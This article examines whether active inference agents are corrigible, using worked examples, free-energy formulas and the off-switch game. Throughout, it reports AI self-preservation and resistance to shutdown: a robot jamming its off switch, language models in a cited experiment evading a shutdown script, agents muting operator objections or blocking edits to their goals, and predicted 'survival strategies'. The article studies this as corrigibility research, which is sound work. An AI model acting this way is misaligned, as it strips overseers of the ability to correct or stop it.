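# Would an active inference agent accept being shut down or resist it?

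## How an active inference agent chooses actions, and what corrigibility requires

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive and act. It came out of neuroscience in the mid-2000s, largely through Karl Friston's work, and engineers have since used it to build robots and software agents. An active inference agent has a probability model of its surroundings. The model also covers the observations the agent is supposed to make, and the agent acts to make those observations likely. Much AI research instead describes goals as numerical rewards for the agent to maximize. A well-known flaw of reward-maximizing agents is that they tend to have a reason to stop people from switching them off. Researchers disagree about whether active inference agents share this flaw.

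### Why a reward maximizer has a reason to stay on

A reward maximizer is an agent that chooses the plan with the highest expected sum of rewards. Suppose a warehouse robot earns one point for every parcel it moves and expects to move 40 more today, but there is a 50% chance that its operator will switch it off in the next minute. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it expects 20 points. If it jams the switch, which takes as long as moving three parcels, it expects 37. It therefore jams the switch because it can't earn points once it is off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

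*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) makes the general version of this argument for agents that maximize a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes such as a sum of rewards. For almost any such function, the agent can score higher if it keeps running, so it has an incentive to prevent its shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument is a special case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources.

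The argument applies only to agents that know about the switch and can affect whether it is used. Thornley contrasts these agents with MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that people could turn it off and can't stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. Whether a more capable agent shuts down also depends on its own preferences.

This argument is informal and has gaps. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lays out the steps: self-preservation would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals, so agents with those goals are likely to pursue it, so they are likely to avoid shutdown. The first inference can fail because an agent may have several goals at once, and one of them may be to respect what people want. Staying on could serve one goal and damage another, in which case whether the agent avoids shutdown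 depends on how it weighs them. The warehouse robot has no such conflict because its designer gave it only goals about parcels.

There is some evidence from real systems, but it's hard to interpret. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. A prompt telling the models to comply cut this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind then tested three leading models and found that the resistance vanished once the instructions explained how to comply. All of these models are now out of date, and none is a textbook reward maximizer. The results fit the argument,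 but they also fit a simpler explanation, that the models treated the instruction to finish the problems as more important.

### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues define corrigibility as more than accepting shutdown. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent tends to repair it, or at least tells the programmers. It also preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

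They also listed five conditions for the narrower problem of a shutdown button. The agent's utility function must give it an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button, but no incentive to prevent the press and none to cause it. Any agents it builds must obey the button too. In all other respects, the agent should do its ordinary job.

The warehouse robot shows why the condition against causing a shutdown is needed. Suppose the designer rewards the robot with some number of points whenever it shuts down on request. If the reward is below 34 points, the robot still does better by jamming the switch. If it is above 46, the robot does better by spending three parcels' worth of time provoking the operator into pressing the button. If tampering lost the robot no points, only a reward of exactly 40 would leave it with no reason to interfere. Soares and colleagues proved, in a model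 with three time steps, that too low a payoff for shutdown creates an incentive to prevent it and too high a payoff creates an incentive to cause it. In their simplest example, a payoff set at the right level removes both incentives, but they knew of no utility function that met all five conditions.

Thornley uses a shorter list. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The last condition rules out an agent that does nothing, which would be easy to switch off but useless, so developers would build something else. The list doesn't require the agent to repair the button, let people modify it, or pass corrigibility on to its successors. Thorstad would drop the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent about to do something catastrophic might do well to ask people to stop it.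 The later comparison with reward maximization draws on theorems Thornley proved about when agents will interfere with the button.

Soares and colleagues also thought it unwise to build a system with an incentive to resist shutdown and then block the ways it could act on that incentive, since a capable system might find a way that nobody had blocked. They wanted a system in which the incentive never arises. By that standard, judging an active inference agent requires looking at how it scores its options and whether staying on gets a better score, not just observing that it shut down when told to.

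### The agent's model of the world

*Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of an agent in a world with a finite number of states and discrete time steps. The agent never sees these states directly, so they are called hidden states, and it has to work them out from its observations. Its generative model is a probability model of how hidden states change, how they produce observations and which observations the agent prefers.

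The simplest active inference model has four parts, usually labeled A, B, C and D. For example, an agent might pick berries and taste them. The hidden state is whether the berry in its hand is ripe, and the observation is a sweet or sour taste.

- A holds the probability of each observation in each hidden state. A ripe berry tastes sweet nine times in ten, and an unripe berry tastes sweet one time in ten.
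- B holds the probability of each next state, given the current state and an action. Picking from the left bush always yields a ripe berry. Picking from the right bush yields a ripe one half of the time.
- C is a probability distribution over observations, and it encodes what the agent prefers. Here it puts 80 percent on sweet and 20 percent on sour.
- D is the agent's belief about the hidden state at the start. The berry already in its hand is as likely to be ripe as not.

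In this field, a "belief" is a probability distribution over some variable. The term doesn't imply consciousness or human-like opinions.

### How the agent updates its beliefs

When an observation arrives, the agent should revise its belief about the hidden state by Bayes' rule. For large models the exact calculation is too expensive, so the agent uses an approximation. It holds a belief Q(s) over hidden states s and adjusts it to make a quantity called variational free energy as small as possible:

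F = E( ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s) ) = D( Q(s) ‖ P(s|o) ) − ln P(o)

Here o is the observation, E is an average taken over Q, and D is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and equals zero when they match. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In this formula, the divergence compares the agent's belief, Q, with the belief that Bayes' rule would give. The last term, −ln P(o), is called the surprise of the observation, and it is higher the less probable the observation was under the model. The agent can't change the surprise of something that has already happened, so it can lower F only by bringing Q closer to the belief that Bayes' rule would give. Since a divergence is never negative, F can't fall below the surprise.

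The agent tastes the berry in its hand, and it's sweet. That observation had a probability of one half under the agent's model, so the surprise is 0.69 nats. If the agent kept believing that ripe and unripe were equally likely, F would be 1.20. If it moves to 90 percent ripe, as Bayes' rule prescribes, F drops to its minimum of 0.69.

The same quantity also equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity measures how far the belief moved from its starting point, and accuracy measures how well the new belief accounts for the observation. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, interprets this as a trade-off in which a good update fits the new data and discards no more old knowledge than necessary.

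A, B and D all enter this calculation. C does not. The agent's preferences have no effect on what it concludes from a taste.

### How the agent scores a plan

Preferences come in when the agent looks ahead. For each plan π (a sequence of actions, which the literature calls a policy), the agent uses B to forecast the hidden states and A to forecast the observations. It then gives the plan a score called expected free energy, G, where lower is better. There are two common ways to write it. In the first, G is risk plus ambiguity:

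G(π) = D( Q(o|π) ‖ C(o) ) + E H( P(o|s) )

The divergence is the risk, which measures how far the observations the agent forecasts under the plan differ from those it prefers. The second term is the ambiguity, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Ambiguity is high when the plan leads to states in which the sensors provide little information about what is going on. For example, switching on a light in a dark room lowers the ambiguity.

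In the other form, G is minus information gain, minus expected log preference:

G(π) = − E D( Q(s|o,π) ‖ Q(s|π) ) − E ln C(o)

Information gain is how much the agent expects its beliefs about hidden states to change once it sees what happens. Expected log preference is the average of the logarithm of C over the forecast observations. It's large when the plan leads to observations that are probable under C, and it has the same role as expected reward in other frameworks. When a plan has several steps, the agent adds up their scores.

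The two forms give the same number provided the agent's inference is exact. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) proves this line by line. By Bayes' rule, information gain equals the entropy of the forecast observations minus the ambiguity. Risk equals minus that same entropy, minus the expected log preference. Adding ambiguity to risk therefore gives minus the information gain, minus the expected log preference, which is the second form. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes risk and ambiguity as each holding one half of the information term. So seeking information is already part of minimizing the sum of risk and ambiguity, rather than a separate goal.

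Some versions of G, such as the one in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), add a novelty term so that the agent also seeks information about the fixed parameters of its model. Da Costa and colleagues begin from a version in which the agent has preferences over hidden states rather than observations. Champion and colleagues show that this version never gives a lower score than the one above, and that using it limits which preferences over observations a designer can specify. For example, if a sensor is right only 60 percent of the time, no preference over hidden states can produce an 80 percent preference for one of its readings, because solving for one gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1. Published arguments about expected free energy sometimes depend on which version the writer means.

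The information term can determine which action an agent chooses. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use a maze in which cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability and a shock lies on the other side. A cue below the starting point shows which side has the cheese. An agent that goes left or right first has to stay there. Their agent looks only one step ahead, so it can't work out that the cue will help it find the cheese later. Going to the cue is still its best move, because only the cue offers information about the hidden state (one bit).

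### A choice between two bushes

The berry picker now chooses its next berry. It has two plans, left bush or right bush, and two possible observations, sweet or sour. All figures in the table except the probabilities are in nats.

| | Left bush | Right bush |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability of sweet | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Risk | 0.037 | 0.223 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| G, as risk plus ambiguity | 0.362 | 0.548 |
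| Information gain | 0 | 0.368 |
| Expected log preference | −0.362 | −0.916 |
| G, as minus information gain minus expected log preference | 0.362 | 0.548 |
| Probability of choosing the plan | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The left bush has the lower G by either calculation. It offers no information, since the agent already knows that its berries are ripe. The right bush is a gamble, but tasting a berry from it would tell the agent something about that berry. On expected log preference alone, the left bush would lead by 0.55 nats, but the information available from the right bush cuts the lead to 0.19. The two terms can easily favor different choices, as they do here. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) notes more generally that a plan may come closer to the preferred observations but yield less information, or the other way round.

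The last row comes from the rule that turns scores into choices. The agent gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G), so plans with lower scores are more likely, and a small difference in score produces only a slight preference. Many versions first multiply G by a precision parameter. With a precision of 16, the left bush's share rises from 55 percent to about 95. Versions also differ in how the agent finally picks an action. Da Costa and colleagues have it take the most probable action, which here means the left bush every time. Heins's tutorial for the software package pymdp, *Active inference from scratch*, draws the action at random from the probabilities. The difference hardly matters for berries, but it matters for a shutdown button. An agent that gives a 55 percent probability to leaving the button alone would always do so under the first rule, but only 55 percent of the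 time under the second.

Heins's tutorial also gives an extreme example, in which the agent stands in the middle of a three-by-three grid and C puts all of its probability on the square to the right. Moving right scores zero. Moving left scores 36.84, and the agent has about a one in ten thousand trillion chance of choosing it. The true score for moving left is infinite, because C gives that observation a probability of zero and the logarithm of zero is not finite. The program outputs 36.84, the natural logarithm of 10 to the power 16, because it uses a tiny positive number in place of zero. The agent will therefore do almost anything to avoid an outcome that the designer leaves out of C altogether.

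### What it means for a preference to be a belief

An active inference agent's goal is a probability distribution, which the literature calls a prior belief, whereas a reward maximizer's goal is a number attached to outcomes. Da Costa and colleagues compare this prior to an optimism bias because it gives preferred sensations a higher probability than they would otherwise have, which makes plans that bring them about more plausible.

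The usual design holds C fixed, so the agent goes on "believing" that 80 percent of its berries will be sweet even if it keeps tasting sour ones. If C were an ordinary belief, the sour berries would change it. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of human body temperature. People are born with a preference for something near 37°C, and in the model, being cold never changes that preference. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, whom Filan interviewed in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, explains that the early literature called such preferences "fixed priors", a term he thinks is very unfortunate. If a person's temperature drops, the mismatch between the fixed prior and the sensation won't go away by itself, so the person has to do something about it, such as putting on a sweater.

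The agent also has two separate distributions over future observations, which Champion and colleagues call the forecast and the target. The forecast is what the agent expects given A, B and its current beliefs, and the target is its preferences, C. At the right bush, the agent expects a sweet taste with probability 0.5 and prefers one with probability 0.8. These don't contradict each other, and the risk of 0.223 measures the gap between them. Champion and colleagues complain that papers often write both distributions as P(o), and that this hides real inconsistencies. Wilson and colleagues see the separation as close to the philosophical distinction between belief and desire. Their agent can believe it is in one state while desiring an observation that hasn't happened yet.

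So for practical purposes, C is a goal. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* states that writing C into the generative model is a convention, not something the framework requires. C also doesn't have to stay fixed. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), preferences depend on the data the agent has seen, so the agent can learn them. This matters for correction because an agent with a fixed C cannot conclude that its goals were wrong, while an agent that learns C might, depending on what it counts as evidence.

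### A description of things that last, and a design for agents

Two ideas share the vocabulary of free energy, and arguments about shutdown go wrong when they run together.

One is the free energy principle, which holds that anything that persists can be described as minimizing the surprise of its sensory states. De Vries lists three assumptions behind the derivation. The system moves under a mixture of regular forces and random noise. Its long-run distribution over states is stable, so it keeps returning to the same limited range of conditions. It also has a boundary, called a Markov blanket, through which all interaction between inside and outside must pass. Given these assumptions, the system's internal states and actions tend to drift back toward conditions that are typical of it. One can then read that drift as if the system were inferring the causes of its sensations and acting to keep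 those sensations in range, though De Vries notes that the dynamics don't require this reading.

Da Costa and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, identify preferences with the long-run distribution, so nobody sets them, and a bacterium "prefers" whatever condition it is usually in. Kulveit wonders whether trying to explain everything this way is too ambitious, and other critics have gone further.

The other idea is active inference as a way to design agents. An engineer chooses A, B, C and D and writes a program that updates beliefs by lowering F and picks plans by lowering G. In *EcoNet* (2025), which applies the method to household energy, C is a vector of preferences that the agent tries to satisfy while reducing its uncertainty. Such an agent doesn't have to be good at surviving, and the formula for G doesn't require C to favour the agent's continued operation. A designer could write a C that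 ranks "I have received a stop signal and complied" above every other observation.

The two ideas are easy to confuse because both use G. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) derives expected free energy from the physics of persisting systems and then uses it to simulate behaviour. But the claim that things that persist act as if they avoid falling apart is close to a definition of persisting, and it doesn't by itself show that a particular robot will guard its off switch. To predict that, one has to know what the robot's C contains and how its model represents being off.

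There are roughly three views on whether an active inference agent would be corrigible. Some people think it would accept correction, because it acts under uncertainty and can treat an instruction to stop as information about what people want. Others think it would protect itself, because it is built to keep its observations within a preferred range and shutdown would take it out of that range. Still others think active inference alone doesn't determine the answer, which depends on the model and preferences the agent is given.

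## The case that it would accept correction

Bo Wen makes the most direct claim that active inference favours correction. In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025), he writes that the drive to minimize surprise "promotes corrigibility and responsiveness to corrective feedback". Other researchers support the case less directly, arguing that expected free energy makes an agent cautious, that people can read and edit its preferences, and that an agent curious about people will ask before it acts. Theorems support only the argument about asking, and they come from outside active inference.

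### Surprise as a reason to accept correction

Wen, who works at IBM, wants to build active inference agents out of large language models. In his design, the four parts of the generative model are written as sentences instead of tables of numbers. An entry in B might be a statement that a "rotate" operation turns a pattern clockwise by 90 degrees and keeps its structure. An entry in C might be an instruction to keep solutions simple while passing every test. To choose a plan, the agent uses the language model to compare the options in words, once by information gain and preferences and once by risk and ambiguity. The language model then reconciles the two rankings.

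Many such agents form a hierarchy, with human values at the outermost layer. Higher agents send preferences down to lower ones, and lower agents report their prediction errors back up. Each preference comes with a precision, or level of confidence. The higher the precision, the less room the lower agent has to respond to new evidence, so a very confident preference works like an order. The designers would also write fixed safety constraints into the prompts at the start.

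Wen doesn't explain why low surprise should lead an agent to accept correction. The most plausible reason is that a correction is an unexpected observation. If an operator objects to what the agent is doing, the agent's model of what the operator wants was probably wrong. The agent lowers its free energy by revising that model, and it then makes better plans and hears fewer objections.

But an agent can make objections rare in more than one way. Suppose C gives an objection a probability of 1 percent, so a plan certain to draw one has a risk of 4.6 nats. The agent can avoid this by doing the work as the operator likes, or by muting the channel through which the operator objects. If both plans make objections equally unlikely, this part of the score is the same for both, and muting the channel may well be less work. Revising beliefs doesn't remove the problem either, because C takes no part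 in belief updating. The agent can learn exactly what the operator objects to and still prefer the same outcomes.

The hierarchy is a better reason than surprise to expect the agents to accept correction. If the people at the top rewrite a sentence in C, the agents below start planning with the new sentence. But this comes from how Wen connects the agents, and an engineer could connect reward maximizers the same way by letting people rewrite their rewards. It also works only if the lower agents can't influence what the people at the top decide. In this design they probably can, because the higher levels rely on reports from below.

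Wen himself expects some of the behaviour that worries people about reward maximizers. He predicts that instrumental convergence will emerge as his agents evolve, and that they will preserve themselves and build reputations that help them bargain for resources. He asks future researchers to watch for the "survival strategies" of obsolete agents that face being phased out. One of his examples is an agent that reports a 12 percent error in its model of colours and recommends gradual updates to preserve its 92 percent accuracy on shapes. This agent is arguing that people should change it slowly, though its advice may also be sensible engineering. Higher agents may also prefer to give work to agents with a record of low error, which gives the lower ones a reason to protect that record.

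He thinks his design would restrain these tendencies. Agents would have to express any instrumental goal in plain language, as an extension of their stated preferences, and people could audit each agent's history of errors. This argument is about how people would catch self-preservation, so it is weaker than the original claim that minimizing surprise makes agents corrigible. Soares and colleagues wanted a system in which the incentive to resist never arises.

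Wen ran no experiment and calls his predictions hypothetical. He proposes testing them on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, and measuring how well agents respond to human feedback mid-task and how far their preferences drift from the original constraints. To do well on both measures, an agent would have to tell a legitimate correction from other pressure to change, and the proposal doesn't explain how it would do that.

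Roman Leventov is less confident. He expects sufficiently intelligent reinforcement learning agents to become active inference agents by default, and he wrote in a forum comment that it is "far from obvious" to him that such agents are corrigible even in principle.

### Caution about outcomes the preferences make improbable

In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Friston and their co-authors argue from the formula for G itself that the risk term makes an agent avoid outcomes to which its preferences give a low probability.

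Risk is the average, over the outcomes the agent forecasts, of the logarithm of each outcome's forecast probability divided by its probability under C. Neglecting something that C favours adds little risk. If C divides its probability equally between delivering by road and delivering by rail, an agent that always uses the road has a risk of 0.69 nats. A plan certain to end in an outcome with a one-in-a-million probability under C has a risk of 13.8 nats. Statisticians call this kind of divergence mode-seeking, because a forecast can have low risk if it covers only one of the outcomes C favours, but not if it gives much probability to outcomes that are very unlikely under C.

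Suppose the warehouse robot from earlier now runs on active inference and can take a parcel by a fast route or a slow one. The fast route carries a 1 percent chance of injuring someone. C assigns 90 percent probability to an on-time delivery, a small share to an injury and the rest to a late delivery. The robot can see clearly which of the three outcomes has happened, so ambiguity is zero and only risk matters.

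| | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: on time | 98% | 80% |
| Forecast: late | 1% | 20% |
| Forecast: injury | 1% | 0% |
| Risk if C gives an injury 1 in 100 | 0.061 | 0.065 |
| Risk if C gives an injury 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.153 | 0.044 |

With the second set of preferences, the robot takes the slow route and accepts more late parcels. With the first, it takes the fast route, because that route's 1 percent chance of injury matches the probability of injury in C. The formula is the same in both cases, so the robot is careful with people only if the designer gave harm to them a low enough probability in C.

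The probability of an injury under C may have to be set very low, since the penalty grows only logarithmically as that probability falls. Making an injury a thousand times less probable under C adds less than 0.07 nats to the risk of the fast route, because the robot expects an injury there only one time in a hundred. If it expected one only one time in ten thousand, the increase would be a hundred times smaller. Setting the probability under C to zero would rule out any plan with any chance of an injury, which in a warehouse could be every plan.

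The robot may also have no way to observe injuries. If its sensors register only parcels and times, an injury isn't an outcome in its model, so the risk term can't penalize it. Da Costa and colleagues use a version of G that puts preferences on hidden states. This helps if the model has a hidden state for whether someone is hurt, but a designer has to include that state or the agent has to learn it.

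They add that ambiguity supports caution too. They expect an agent in a new environment to reduce its uncertainty first, until it knows enough to estimate risk properly, as when an assistant asks clarifying questions before starting on a request. This order is reassuring if the agent learns by asking, but less so if it learns by trying things, because it would then explore most adventurously when it knows least about the dangers.

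Even a thoroughly cautious agent needn't be corrigible. Caution here means avoiding what C makes improbable. If C makes an interruption improbable, the same term that leads the robot to avoid injuries also gives it a reason to stay away from the off switch. Da Costa and colleagues present their ideas as conceptual and did not test them, because agents that can learn other agents' models of the world in the way they describe have not yet been developed.

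### Preferences that people can read and edit

To correct an agent's goals, people first have to find them. A neural network trained on rewards has its goals, if it has any, spread over millions of parameters, whereas an active inference agent has them in C. Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* that this makes such agents much easier to understand and audit. The designer labels each factor in the generative model, so an auditor can see from the model's structure what each factor contributes and inspect the agent's beliefs directly. They write that, at one level, committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem".

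The argument has merit for small models, where people can easily read and change an agent's preferences. *Active inference: demystified and compared* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that looks for a Frisbee on a frozen lake of nine squares, one of which has a hole in it. Its preferences are set at 4 nats for reaching the Frisbee and −4 for falling in the hole, so the agent "expects" reaching the Frisbee to be about 3,000 times as likely as falling in. Changing the agent's goal means editing those two numbers, which takes a few seconds.

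In their maze with the cheese, Wilson and colleagues measured the agent's empowerment, which is roughly how many different outcomes it can reliably bring about. It was 1 bit at the start, zero once the agent was stuck on the left or the right, and 1.58 bits after it had seen the cue. They argue that physical constraints can govern an agent with no empowerment, but as empowerment grows, people will have to govern agents by modifying their preferences.

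The simulation didn't test that conclusion, because nobody in it tried to govern the agent by either method. The measurement also depends on how the programmer codes the observations. Wilson and colleagues note that in the usual pymdp version of the maze, which has 24 distinct observations, empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent moves. So changing the coding could move an agent from one category of governance to another.

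Reading C is also not enough to predict what the agent will do. Sajid and colleagues gave their agent a dislike of the hole and no preference for the Frisbee. The agent knew that the hole was in one of two squares and the Frisbee in the other, so it avoided both and wandered around until time ran out. A person who read "avoid the hole" in C might not have foreseen this, because the agent's behavior depends on its beliefs about the lake as well as its preferences. An auditor looking for resistance to shutdown would therefore have to examine A, B and D as well as check that C contains no preference for survival.

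Suppose the berry picker's designer wants to change its preference from sweet to sour, and a third bush has only unripe berries. If the agent allows the edit, it will pick from that bush and taste something sour nine times in ten. Scored by its current preferences, this future has a G of 1.47 per berry, which is worse than the 0.36 it gets if it keeps picking from the left bush. An agent that could foresee the edit and block it would therefore have a reason to do so. The actual berry picker has no action for blocking edits and no representation of them, so its designer can change C freely. This safety comes from what the agent's model leaves out, as it does with MuZero, and it may not last in a more capable agent that models its own design.

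#### When nobody wrote the preferences down

Hand-written preferences are practical only when there are few possible observations. A camera with just 100 black-or-white pixels has about 10 to the power 30 possible readings, far too many for anyone to list and rate. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), a review of active inference with deep learning, reports that, for this reason, artificial agents have rarely used preferred observations as goals. Some researchers instead reuse the reward functions of existing reinforcement learning tasks. The goal is then exactly as readable as the reward function was, so active inference doesn't make it any easier to read.

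In other work, the agent learns its preferences. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) have the agent learn C from expert demonstrations. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) introduces a deep active inference agent that learns its preferences from its own experience, without any reward. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) compares ways of shaping C, but only in a small grid world, and leaves learned preferences and deep-learning versions to future work.

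Sajid and colleagues found that learned preferences can go wrong even on a grid of nine squares. When they let the agent on the frozen lake learn its own preferences, it came to prefer holes because it met them first. The mistake was easy to see because the researchers could print out C. A C learned over camera images would be a neural network, and its owners would again have to work out what preferences it had encoded.

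Wen makes a similar criticism from inside the field. He writes that in complex environments, preferences stored as numeric matrices are "no more transparent than neural network weights". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a generative model removes the explainability problem, though the two views seem to differ mostly over the size of the model. Wen proposes writing the preferences in ordinary language. Yet he warns, when discussing other systems, that a model may learn to produce safe-sounding statements that have little to do with what it does. He also concedes that research on how language models work internally casts doubt on how transparent language makes them.

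Readable preferences are an advantage for small, hand-built agents and make it easier for people to correct them, but they don't give the agent a reason to accept the correction.

### Asking before acting

The strongest argument is that when the agent doesn't know what someone wants, an instruction to stop is useful evidence. An agent that minimizes G seeks information, including information about other agents if its model includes them. Da Costa and colleagues describe such agents as "naturally curious" about others and expect them to ask people about their states and plans.

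*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) supports this idea formally, although it uses expected utility rather than G. A robot is considering an action that could help or harm a person. It can bypass the person and act at once, which includes disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can tell the person what it plans to do and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is.

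Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the person never makes a mistake, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by leaving the off switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It's strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way, even if it is very confident that the action is good. They compare this to the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average, because the robot learns from the person's choice whether the action is worth taking.

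#### When people make mistakes

Real people sometimes stop a good action or allow a bad one. If they do each with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so it beats acting at once only when e is below 0.4. If a person presses the switch at random, e is 0.5 and waiting is worth 1, less than acting at once. So it matters that the robot sees the press as a choice made for a reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the incentive to wait disappears if the robot treats the person as an ordinary part of the environment, like lightning.

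When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer to a person only if the person's error rate is lower than the probability that the action is harmful. If that probability is 40 percent, the robot will defer even to someone who is wrong 35 percent of the time. If the robot learns more and becomes 95 percent sure that the action is good, it will defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5 percent of the time. Curiosity leads the agent to ask at first, but it also usually leads the agent to learn more, which weakens its reason to ask later.

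For the case in which the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived an exact formula for the advantage of waiting:

Δ = σ² E(π′) − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is how quickly that probability rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess (C does not stand for preferences here). The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's choices track what is good for them. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if people overruled it at random. In the paper's example of a case where the second term is larger, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a good estimate of what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the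 toddler an off switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that five statistics determine its choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are only partly rational, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what they want. This favours active inference, in which every calculation includes uncertainty. But a designer can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

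#### What curiosity adds

These results concern agents that maximize expected value. An active inference agent also counts information gain, which doesn't necessarily favour asking. The following illustration is worked out from the definitions and is not a published result.

Suppose one point in the game equals a tenth of a nat of log preference. C then assigns a probability of about 67 percent to a good outcome, 24 percent to nothing happening and 9 percent to a bad outcome. The hidden state is whether the action is good for the person. If the agent acts, it immediately observes the outcome. If the person stops it, the press is the last thing it observes.

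| | Expected points | Expected log preference | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | −1.208 | 0.673 | 0.535 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | −1.408 | 0 | 1.408 |
| Wait for a person who never errs | 6 | −0.808 | 0.673 | 0.135 |
| Wait for a person who errs 20% of the time | 4 | −1.008 | 0.415 | 0.592 |

If the person never errs, waiting for their decision has the lowest expected free energy (G). This advantage comes entirely from the agent's preferences, not from curiosity, because the agent would learn just as much by acting. If the person errs 20 percent of the time, acting at once has a lower G than waiting, even though waiting is worth twice as many points. This is because a fallible person's veto would leave the agent unsure whether the action would have been good, while acting would let it find out.

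With these numbers, the agent stops deferring when the error rate passes about 17 percent, compared with 40 percent for an agent that cares only about points. Stronger preferences shrink this difference, and if one point equals a full nat, the limit rises to about 37 percent. The result would also change if the agent couldn't see the results of its action, because asking would then be more informative. Curiosity leads an agent to ask when it would learn more from people's answers than from experimenting.

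The mismatch arises because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot and the person have the same goal, whereas an agent that minimizes G also seeks information, which the person may not care about. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), Freedman and Gleave identify a related weakness, which is that the off-switch game lasts only one round. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework that includes the game.) Over several rounds, the agent has more to lose by shutting down, because it could no longer observe, learn or act. They also show that the result is sensitive to human error and to the penalty for asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the agent has other ways to learn what people want, it may have a reason to disable the switch, use those, and decide afterwards.

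### Certainty about its own preferences

A more basic difficulty is that the usual active inference agent has a fixed C, so it isn't uncertain about its goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot certain of the right goal defers only to a person who never makes a mistake. In the example, if the agent were sure that the action was worth +10, waiting could not raise the value it expected and might lower it.

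An agent with a fixed C might still listen to people. If C is a preference for delivering parcels and the operator shouts "stop" because the road ahead is closed, a sensible agent stops, because stopping helps deliver the parcels. But it treats the instruction as advice about delivering parcels. If the operator wants it to stop because the parcels no longer matter, the instruction carries no information relevant to C, and the agent has no reason to obey.

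For the off-switch argument to apply, C has to refer to what people want, and the agent has to be uncertain about what that is. This is the basic idea of assistance games, the family of models that includes the off-switch game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) summarizes the principles: the robot should serve people's preferences instead of its own goals, start out uncertain about those preferences, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

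In active inference, a person's preferences can be one more hidden state for the agent to infer. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes a music speaker that does not fully know its user's tastes and learns them from the user's actions. The user may sometimes want no music, for example when tired or trying to work. A speaker whose purpose is to match what the user wants would treat silence as another possible request, and would have no more reason to resist it than to resist a request for jazz.

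*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) describes another approach, in which the agent infers the other party's preferences and a parameter λ sets how much weight it gives to that party's expected free energy (G) when it plans. Suppose the agent adds λ times the other party's G to its own, and resisting shutdown would lower its own G by 1 nat but raise the other party's by 3. It then complies only if λ is above one third. A designer could choose a large λ, but corrigibility would still depend on that value and on how much the agent would gain by resisting each time.

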